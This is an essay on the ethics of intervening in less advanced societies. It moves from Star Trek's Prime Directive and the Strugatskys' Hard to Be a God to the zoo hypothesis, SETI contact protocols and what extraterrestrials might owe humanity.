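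The best reply is that helpers' motives do not stay good. The encomienda and Leopold II's rule in the Congo both began with promises of help. Successful helpers gain power over people who cannot hold them to account, which attracts others who want that power. In "Patterns of Force" (1968), a historian named John Gill gives a less advanced planet a government modelled on Nazi Germany, hoping for its efficiency without its cruelty. A subordinate takes control of Gill, and the regime turns to genocide.

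Varoufakis thinks the great merit of the directive is that it makes an intervener's motives irrelevant. Nobody has to find out whether an invader sincerely wants to free women or only says so, because the invasion is wrong in either case. This is a powerful reason for a strict rule against conquest, since conquerors nearly always say they mean well and often believe it. It is a much weaker reason to forbid a short rescue, such as the one that saved Sarjenka's planet, because the ship left nobody behind who could have become the planet's ruler.

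Helpers who have already interfered face a different choice, because leaving may abandon people to harm that the helpers caused. Starfleet lets its captains repair such damage. *Strange New Worlds 101*, on the official *Star Trek* website, describes a later story in which a Starfleet battle has brought a less advanced society close to disaster. Captain Pike intervenes because he considers Starfleet responsible, and the society makes peace. Claims for repair after colonial rule also rest on the principle that those who cause harm should repair it.

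### Critics and defenders

Dvorsky (2007), in *Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid*, attacks the idea that a "natural" course of development deserves protection. He argues that this course is a set of cruel and unconscious processes that humanists ought to resist. His main example is "Dear Doctor", an episode set before the directive existed. The Valakians are dying of a genetic disease that killed 12 million of them in a year, and they ask for a cure. The ship's doctor finds one but withholds it because he thinks evolution favours the Menk, who share the planet and are immune. Dvorsky compares this to refusing to treat cystic fibrosis. He is right, and the case is worse than "Homeward" because the Valakians had asked for help.

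He is less convincing when he says that if interference makes things worse, the helpers should refine their strategies and try again. The helpers would learn from each failure, but it would harm the people they had come to help.

In *Interference by Default*, Tyktor objects that the threshold assumes all societies follow one path, with the Federation's own achievement near the end of it. A species might have excellent science and just institutions but live where it could never build a starship, and the Federation would ignore it for ever. Tyktor adds that the rule suits the Federation, which keeps a greater share of the galaxy's wealth and admits only members who resemble it.

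One reader answered that warp drive is a practical boundary rather than a reward for merit, since a people that can travel between the stars will soon meet others anyway. This is a good reason to make first contact at that point, but not a reason to let a people die before they reach it.

The same reader argued that contact between very unequal societies can destroy the weaker one, even if nobody intends mistreatment, because newcomers with better technology outcompete it. Another reader replied that the Federation could forbid slavery, displacement and forced conversion without forbidding contact. Which of them is right depends on whether the stronger society can control its own people. Spain failed to do so in the Americas, and the Federation's captains often break the directive without punishment. Where such control is weak, a ban on contact is easier to enforce than a ban on abuse, because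 a ship's arrival is easier to spot than a swindle. Ben Adams, who writes for the site that published Tyktor's essay, points out a drawback of banning contact, which is that keeping penicillin from people who might want it is deeply paternalistic.

### A god's gifts

Two years before *Star Trek* began, the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky published *Hard to Be a God*, a novel about an observer who comes to hate his orders not to interfere. Anton, a historian from a peaceful communist Earth, lives under the name Don Rumata in Arkanar, a medieval kingdom on another planet. As Gautam Bhatia explains in Strange Horizons (2015), he is one of fifty observers whose "basis theory" predicts that every society will pass from feudalism through absolutism and capitalism to communism. Any intervention, however kind, would supposedly disrupt this progress. Anton's superiors use the theory to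 justify leaving people to suffer, although Mill had used a theory of stages to justify governing "backward" peoples.

Don Reba, the chief minister, then begins to murder writers, scholars and anyone else who can read. The theory has no place for a fascist in a feudal kingdom. Anton complains to his superior that the policy amounts to "a scientifically justified inaction", and he smuggles as many scholars abroad as he can. One of them is a physician, Budach, whom he has rescued from prison. Anton asks him what he would request from a god who could grant any wish, and finds fault with each answer:

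| Budach's request | Anton's objection |
|---|---|
| Give people food, clothing and shelter | The strong would take them from the weak |
| Punish the cruel | The strongest of the weak would replace them and become cruel in turn |
| Give people everything, and stop them taking it from one another | They would forget how to work and become the god's pets |
| Make them love work and knowledge above all else | This would replace humanity with a different one |

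Budach concludes that the god should either wipe people out and make better ones, or leave them alone to go their own way. Anton answers that his heart is full of pity and he cannot do that.

Not all of Anton's objections hold outside the novel. The cash transfers in Kenya did not make people work less, though $1,000 cannot buy everything a person could want. His last objection is the strongest, because a god who rewrote people's desires would end their way of life as surely as Reba could. The argument from independence, which failed for the Boraalans, applies well here.

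Every request in the table would change the whole of society. Budach never asks for anything small, such as a cure for one disease or safe passage across a border. Anton has already freed Budach, however, and none of the objections applies to that. The conversation is therefore a strong argument against remaking a society, but it gives hardly any reason not to help the people in it.

In the blog essay *Hard to Be a God by The Strugatskys*, Smus takes the novel's lesson to be that progress cannot come from outside. That is close to the basis theory, which has failed to explain Reba. Bhatia's reading, that the novel leaves the question open, fits the text better.

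Near the end, soldiers come to arrest Kira, the woman Anton loves, and one of them shoots her. Anton takes his swords and kills his way through the city to reach Reba in the palace. His killings are weak evidence that helpers' motives do not stay pure, because he had mostly been obeying a rule against helping. For years he had lived among murderers with the power to stop them but orders to watch. Hidden observers also do harm in *Star Trek*, where an accident at one of their posts leads the people of Mintaka III to worship Picard as a god. If Earth had meant to leave Arkanar alone, it would not have sent anyone to study it.

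## What extraterrestrials would owe humanity

In Star Trek, Starfleet crews follow the Prime Directive by hiding from planets like Earth. If real civilisations follow a similar rule, humanity is the less advanced party and would not know it. People who usually see themselves as possible helpers would then have to ask what help they would want, and on what terms.

Nobody has detected an extraterrestrial civilisation, so everything in this debate is conjecture. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" Most answers concern how common life is or how hard interstellar travel is. Some are based on the idea that beings who know far more than humans might stay away for ethical reasons.

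### The zoo hypothesis

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, explains why the lack of evidence for other civilisations is surprising. The Galaxy's rocky planets are on average about 7 billion years old, which is about 2.5 billion years older than Earth. If life is common and develops technology about as fast as it did here, many civilisations should be far ahead of us. Yet none has taken over Earth, although its life has been detectable from space for billions of years.

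In 1973 the American astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations know about us and deliberately keep away. They might think us too primitive, believe it is dangerous to interfere with a people at our stage, or want to study us.

These motives differ morally. Brazil keeps strangers away from isolated peoples to protect them, whereas aliens who kept Earth as a zoo for their historians would resemble a researcher who watches a village starve to record the famine. Indifference could also produce the same silence, so isolation is not evidence of kindness. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) describes a computer simulation in which a small civilisation survived beside a dominant one only because the larger one had stopped expanding.

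Forgan (2018) argues in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* that extraterrestrials could keep Earth isolated for long only if a single civilisation is within range of us, or if all those within range have agreed to leave us alone. Agreement becomes less likely as the number of civilisations grows, and a single civilisation breaking it could end our isolation.

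Another researcher, Hair, had suggested that the Galaxy's first civilisation set the rules. It might have been alone for up to 300 million years, and could then have passed its culture to the second, which passed it to the third, and so on. Forgan objects that culture cannot travel faster than light. If a civilisation arises a time *T* after the previous one and at a distance *D* from it, he calculates

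*H* = (*cT*)² − *D*²

where *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is negative, the older civilisation's message arrives too late to shape the younger one from the start. In Forgan's simplest model, which scattered civilisations at random, *H* was negative about as often as it was positive. He also ran 30 more realistic simulations of a galaxy with few civilisations, and the chain broke at least once in every one. In a crowded galaxy the results were worse.

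If a link breaks, the first civilisation could still reach later ones directly, provided it lasted long enough. Forgan thinks this improbable, because civilisations in his models arise over billions of years. Civilisations might also receive the rule and disobey it, as Spanish colonists did with rules from the Crown.

One powerful neighbouring civilisation could protect Earth without the agreement of all the others, much as India's coastguard protects North Sentinel Island. But it would have to block radio signals as well as ships, since a civilisation that disagreed could use a strong transmitter to reveal itself from thousands of light-years away. Forgan's objection therefore seriously weakens the hypothesis but does not refute it.

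Crawford reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the choice is "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilisations have been very rare. He thinks rarity is more likely because he doubts that many independent civilisations would all keep the same rules. As a partial test, he suggests searching lunar soil for tiny specks of unusual alloys shed by space industries. Starlight would push these specks out between the stars, and even civilisations carefully avoiding contact with us might be unable to keep them out of the solar system. Finding them would show that someone had built spacecraft, though not that anyone was watching us.

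### Ethical beings who do harm

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts possible contacts by their effects on humanity. At best, extraterrestrials might help us end hunger and disease, or explain how to avoid destroying ourselves. Contact might make little difference if they stayed hidden or had nothing useful to tell us. At worst, they might enslave or kill us. The paper gives no probabilities, so the large number of harmful scenarios does not mean harm is likely.

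Its most interesting villains are not selfish. Baum and colleagues call a civilisation "universalist" if it values something, such as lives or happiness, equally wherever it occurs. Such a civilisation would have no bias against humans, but it could still harm us for any of these reasons:

- It might think that it could support more lives by using Earth's resources in another way.
- It might value civilisations, conclude that humanity would eventually destroy others, and strike before we spread.
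- It might value ecosystems and remove humans to save other species.

A strict utilitarian would have to take the first reason seriously, but people who think that individuals have rights would deny that beings who acted on it were good at all. Singer's rescue principle would not require acting on it, because the principle does not require anyone to prevent harm by doing something wrong in itself. Acting on the second reason would resemble preventive war, and Las Casas's objection applies to it, since nearly everyone who died would have had no part in the supposed threat. A powerful civilisation with impartial concern for everyone is therefore safe only if it also accepts limits on what it may do to people for the sake of a better total.

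Kind visitors could also harm us by accident. They might bring a disease, although microbes that evolved elsewhere may be unable to infect humans. Baum and colleagues worry that meeting a vastly superior culture could demoralise humanity, even if we were free to refuse its knowledge. They argue that contact between modern and Stone Age societies has usually destroyed the Stone Age ones. But infection and the loss of land did much of that damage, and the old beliefs at Edward River survived decades of contact. The risk is a better reason for extraterrestrials to reveal themselves gradually than to stay hidden.

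### Limited knowledge for young civilisations

Guillermo Lemarchand, an Argentine researcher, imagines a more cautious benevolence in *Counting on Beauty* (2008). He suggests that advanced civilisations would let younger ones develop on their own, under a galactic quarantine guided by a law he calls *Lex Galactica*. Because they would also want to help others fulfil their potential, they would give a young civilisation only very limited information about science and technology, for fear that it would use more to destroy itself. Older civilisations, having survived such dangers, could safely learn more.

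Withholding knowledge from humanity for its own good is paternalism by omission, in Dworkin's sense, if humanity has a claim to that knowledge. Withholding it can still be reasonable. Someone who knew how to build a cheap and devastating weapon would have good grounds for not broadcasting the instructions, even if listeners wanted them. The weapon could kill people who had never asked for it, and protecting those people is not paternalistic.

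The argument is much weaker for knowledge that is hard to misuse. A warning that an asteroid will hit Earth would save lives without arming anybody. Medical knowledge falls in between, since understanding a disease can help both doctors and makers of biological weapons. A careful helper would judge each piece of knowledge separately instead of judging humanity's maturity as a whole. Trusteeship officials made that kind of overall judgement when they declared a people unready for self-government, as if readiness for one task determined readiness for every other.

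Lemarchand also points out that extraterrestrials cannot send suitable advice until they know we exist. When he wrote, Earth's broadcasts had travelled only about 70 light-years, so any civilisation farther away could not have received them.

### Whether survival makes a civilisation good

Lemarchand's confidence in older civilisations rests on the view that superior science combined with inferior morals is unstable. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, develop this into an argument about who is likely to be out there:

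1. Most Earth-like planets are much older than Earth, by about 2 billion years at the median, so most extraterrestrial civilisations are probably older than ours.
2. Every technological civilisation faces dangers of its own making, such as nuclear war.
3. Civilisations that cannot control their aggression eventually destroy themselves.
4. Those that remain are therefore likely to be morally better than we are.

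Ćirković and Katić call such beings "post-persons" because they reason morally and always act on their conclusions, though the two writers allow that a weaker definition would do. They argue that humanity has a duty to search for these beings because we could learn from them. They compare this learning to a religious conversion, which has value only if it is entirely free. They do not suggest that moral superiority would give anyone a right to rule us, whereas Sepúlveda thought that Spain's greater prudence gave it a right to rule.

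The argument allows that some civilisations may survive by luck, but Ćirković and Katić say that luck averages out over many cases. That is true of the total number of survivors, but some of them will still have been lucky. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations face a danger and 100 of them are exceptionally good. If 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the rest survive, 90 good civilisations and 180 ordinary ones remain. After a second danger, 81 good ones and 36 ordinary ones remain, and after a third, about 73 and 7. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument works only if civilisations face repeated dangers.

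A civilisation may not face such dangers repeatedly. Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, note that spreading to other planets protects a civilisation against many kinds of destruction. An aggressive people that survived its first crisis by luck and then settled ten planets could go on behaving badly for a very long time. It would also be more likely to reach us than a gentle people that stayed at home.

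Another weakness in the inference from survival to virtue is that a society can avoid destroying itself without being good to outsiders. Fear and constant surveillance might prevent nuclear war as effectively as mutual respect. Even moral progress within a society may not extend to outsiders. Britain gave many working men the vote in 1867, but a decade later its officials in India let millions starve.

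Survival may also favour secrecy and aggression. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that if some species prey on others, those that hide will last longest. A cautious species might destroy a noisy neighbour in case it attracted predators. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, thinks that morality depends partly on a species' biology, and that abundant energy lets a civilisation adopt "higher" ethics, though it may not choose to. A civilisation's age is therefore some evidence that it can control itself, but much weaker evidence that it cares about strangers.

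### Hawking's comparison with Columbus

In a 2010 television documentary, the British physicist Stephen Hawking said that if aliens visited, the outcome would be "much as when Christopher Columbus first landed in America". He imagined them as nomads in massive ships who had used up their own planet's resources, and he thought trying to make contact was "a little too risky", as Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010) reports.

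Other people had used Columbus's voyage as a cheerful image. Charbonneau writes in *Imaginative Cosmos* that NASA launched its first search for extraterrestrial intelligence on 12 October 1992, 500 years after Columbus's landing. One scientist likened listening for signals to sailing the high seas without knowing who was waiting.

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who has spent years studying such comparisons, argues in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006) that people's beliefs about civilisations on Earth inevitably shape their guesses about others. They sometimes take one historical episode as a model and sometimes rely on general assumptions about how civilisations develop. Drawing on her later work, Wright and Oman-Reagan say that the popular accounts of history behind these predictions are "already politicized and partial". They apply this criticism to Hawking's prediction and to hopeful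 ones, such as the astronomer Jill Tarter's view that a civilisation much older than ours would have had to become cooperative.

Disease and Indigenous allies such as the Tlaxcalans helped Spain conquer the Americas, but the popular story of Columbus leaves them out and has the inhabitants collapse before superior Europeans. It also omits how helpless some colonists were. Wright and Oman-Reagan note that more than half of the *Mayflower*'s passengers died within six months of reaching Plymouth, and that the Wampanoag taught the colonists to grow and hunt local food. Extraterrestrials might have no diseases that could infect us, no human allies and no use for our labour or gold, so the comparison cannot support a prediction that contact with them would turn out much the same.

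William Lempert, an anthropologist who works with Indigenous media organisations in Australia, offers a more exact comparison, with James Cook's voyage to the Pacific in 1768, in *From Interstellar Imperialism to Celestial Wayfinding* (2021). The voyage's public purpose was to observe Venus crossing the face of the Sun, which would help astronomers work out the Sun's distance. The president of the Royal Society, the scientific body behind the expedition, forbade Cook to claim land. But Cook also carried sealed orders from the king to look for a southern continent and annex what he could. The observations helped astronomers calculate the distance to within 1 per cent of the modern figure. The voyage also opened the way for the dispossession of Aboriginal Australians and Māori.

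Lempert's example is more worrying than Hawking's because it does not require hostile visitors. Friendly extraterrestrial scientists might report to a government with other plans, or have successors who do. Hawking's caution can therefore be defended on the narrower ground that the weaker side depends entirely on the continued goodwill of a much stronger side that answers to nobody. Contact could still be dangerous even though the Columbus story is selective.

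### What Indigenous scholars told the searchers

In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search for extraterrestrial signals, asked Lempert and three other scholars of Indigenous studies what its scientists should know about making contact. They published their answer three years later. Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement*, make several demands of the searchers:

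- Searchers should acknowledge that nobody can objectively judge one society more "advanced" than another. Skill at sending signals does not imply progress in anything else.
- They should accept that all forms of life have a right to refuse contact.
- Whoever seeks contact should protect the other side from disease and disruption.
- They should adopt ethical principles while they are still listening, not wait until they detect something.

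The statement calls the intention to make contact without such safeguards "immoral". Sonya Atalay, an Indigenous archaeologist, adds that good intentions can still have disastrous effects. Kim TallBear, another member of the group, said in Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022) that some of the scientists were dismissive and talked among themselves during the presentation.

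The first demand is right about whole societies, although their technology can still be compared. The second and third are easier to appreciate with the roles reversed. Most people would want visitors to ask before landing, and would hold them responsible for any epidemic. A right to refuse contact raises the same difficulty as with the Awá, because asking is itself contact. A radio greeting that people could ignore would be a better way to ask than a ship in orbit.

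The group also regards listening as a phase of contact, according to Live Science's *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn*. This view seems too strict if it means that listening needs permission, since a telescope that picks up a stray signal doesn't infect anyone. It is more persuasive as a reason to prepare, because a detection would pressure people to reply before they had agreed on any rules.

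### Who could accept or refuse for humanity

In June 2026 the International Academy of Astronautics, a body of space experts, introduced the first major revision in over 15 years of its rules for handling a possible extraterrestrial signal. The *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) asks discoverers to check a signal with independent observers, then tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. It says nobody should reply until international consultations, through the UN and other representative bodies, have decided whether to answer and what to say. A committee that includes experts in ethics, law and the social sciences would advise.

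The declaration meets only part of what the Indigenous scholars wanted. It requires researchers to work with ethicists on how they handle evidence, but the responsibility it describes is to people on Earth, and it does not mention the senders' right to be left alone. It also does not cover messages that people send before any detection, such as the one astronomers beamed in 1974 from the Arecibo radio telescope towards a star cluster about 21,000 light-years away.

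Crawford points out that the rules are voluntary and unenforceable. He has little confidence in the UN as it stands and wants stronger global institutions. An extraterrestrial that wanted humanity's consent would therefore have nobody to ask. It might hear an invitation from one observatory, a refusal from a government and nothing from most people. Aid agencies face the same problem when they choose whom to consult in a village. Universal consent seems unnecessary for help that can go to everyone and that people may ignore, such as published medical advice. But one observatory's invitation would not be enough to justify anything that would change life on Earth irreversibly.

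### Why no help has come

The views in this debate fit together once one sees that the following statements cannot all be true:

1. Extraterrestrials are near enough to know about us and help.
2. They can help us cheaply.
3. They are good.
4. Good beings who could help cheaply would do so.
5. No help has come.

The puzzle resembles the old theological problem of why a good and all-powerful God allows suffering, except that here it is much easier to deny that the helper is present. Each statement has someone who rejects it, or whose argument gives a reason to:

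| Statement | Who gives it up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They are near | Crawford | Technological civilisations have probably been very rare |
| They can help cheaply | Kent, by implication | Revealing oneself may attract predators |
| They are good | Hawking | They may come to conquer |
| Good beings would help | Ball, if his zookeepers are kind, and Lemarchand | A young civilisation does better with little or no interference |
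| No help has come | Deardorff comes closest | Hidden watchers may already have our interests at heart |

Baum and colleagues, who report Deardorff's idea, do not choose among these answers. Ćirković and Katić insist on the third statement, but their argument only requires good beings to exist somewhere in the universe, so they can reject the first. Forgan's work makes it harder to reject the fourth, because even if most good beings thought it right to keep silent, one that disagreed could send help.

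The fifth statement is hard to deny. Nobody can rule out secret help, but if extraterrestrials were secretly looking after humanity in the twentieth century, they let smallpox kill hundreds of millions of people.

The first is the easiest to give up, even if civilisations have not been rare over the Galaxy's history. Crawford considers an optimistic case in which a new one arises every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would then exist at any time, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away. It would not yet have heard our broadcasts, and any help it sent in reply would take thousands of years more to arrive. Such a civilisation would not be neglecting a duty, because it would not know that we are here.

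Extraterrestrials close to Earth would have much less excuse for silence. The strongest reasons for keeping away from the Awá are that visitors may infect them and cannot explain the danger beforehand. Neither applies to a radio message, which carries no microbes and which people can study for as long as they like before acting on it. The fear of giving us weapons justifies withholding some knowledge, and the fear of shocking us justifies going slowly, but these fears don't justify complete silence for a century after people learnt to use radio. If any beings near Earth have known about us all that time and could have helped safely, they are probably not good, or at least not good to us.
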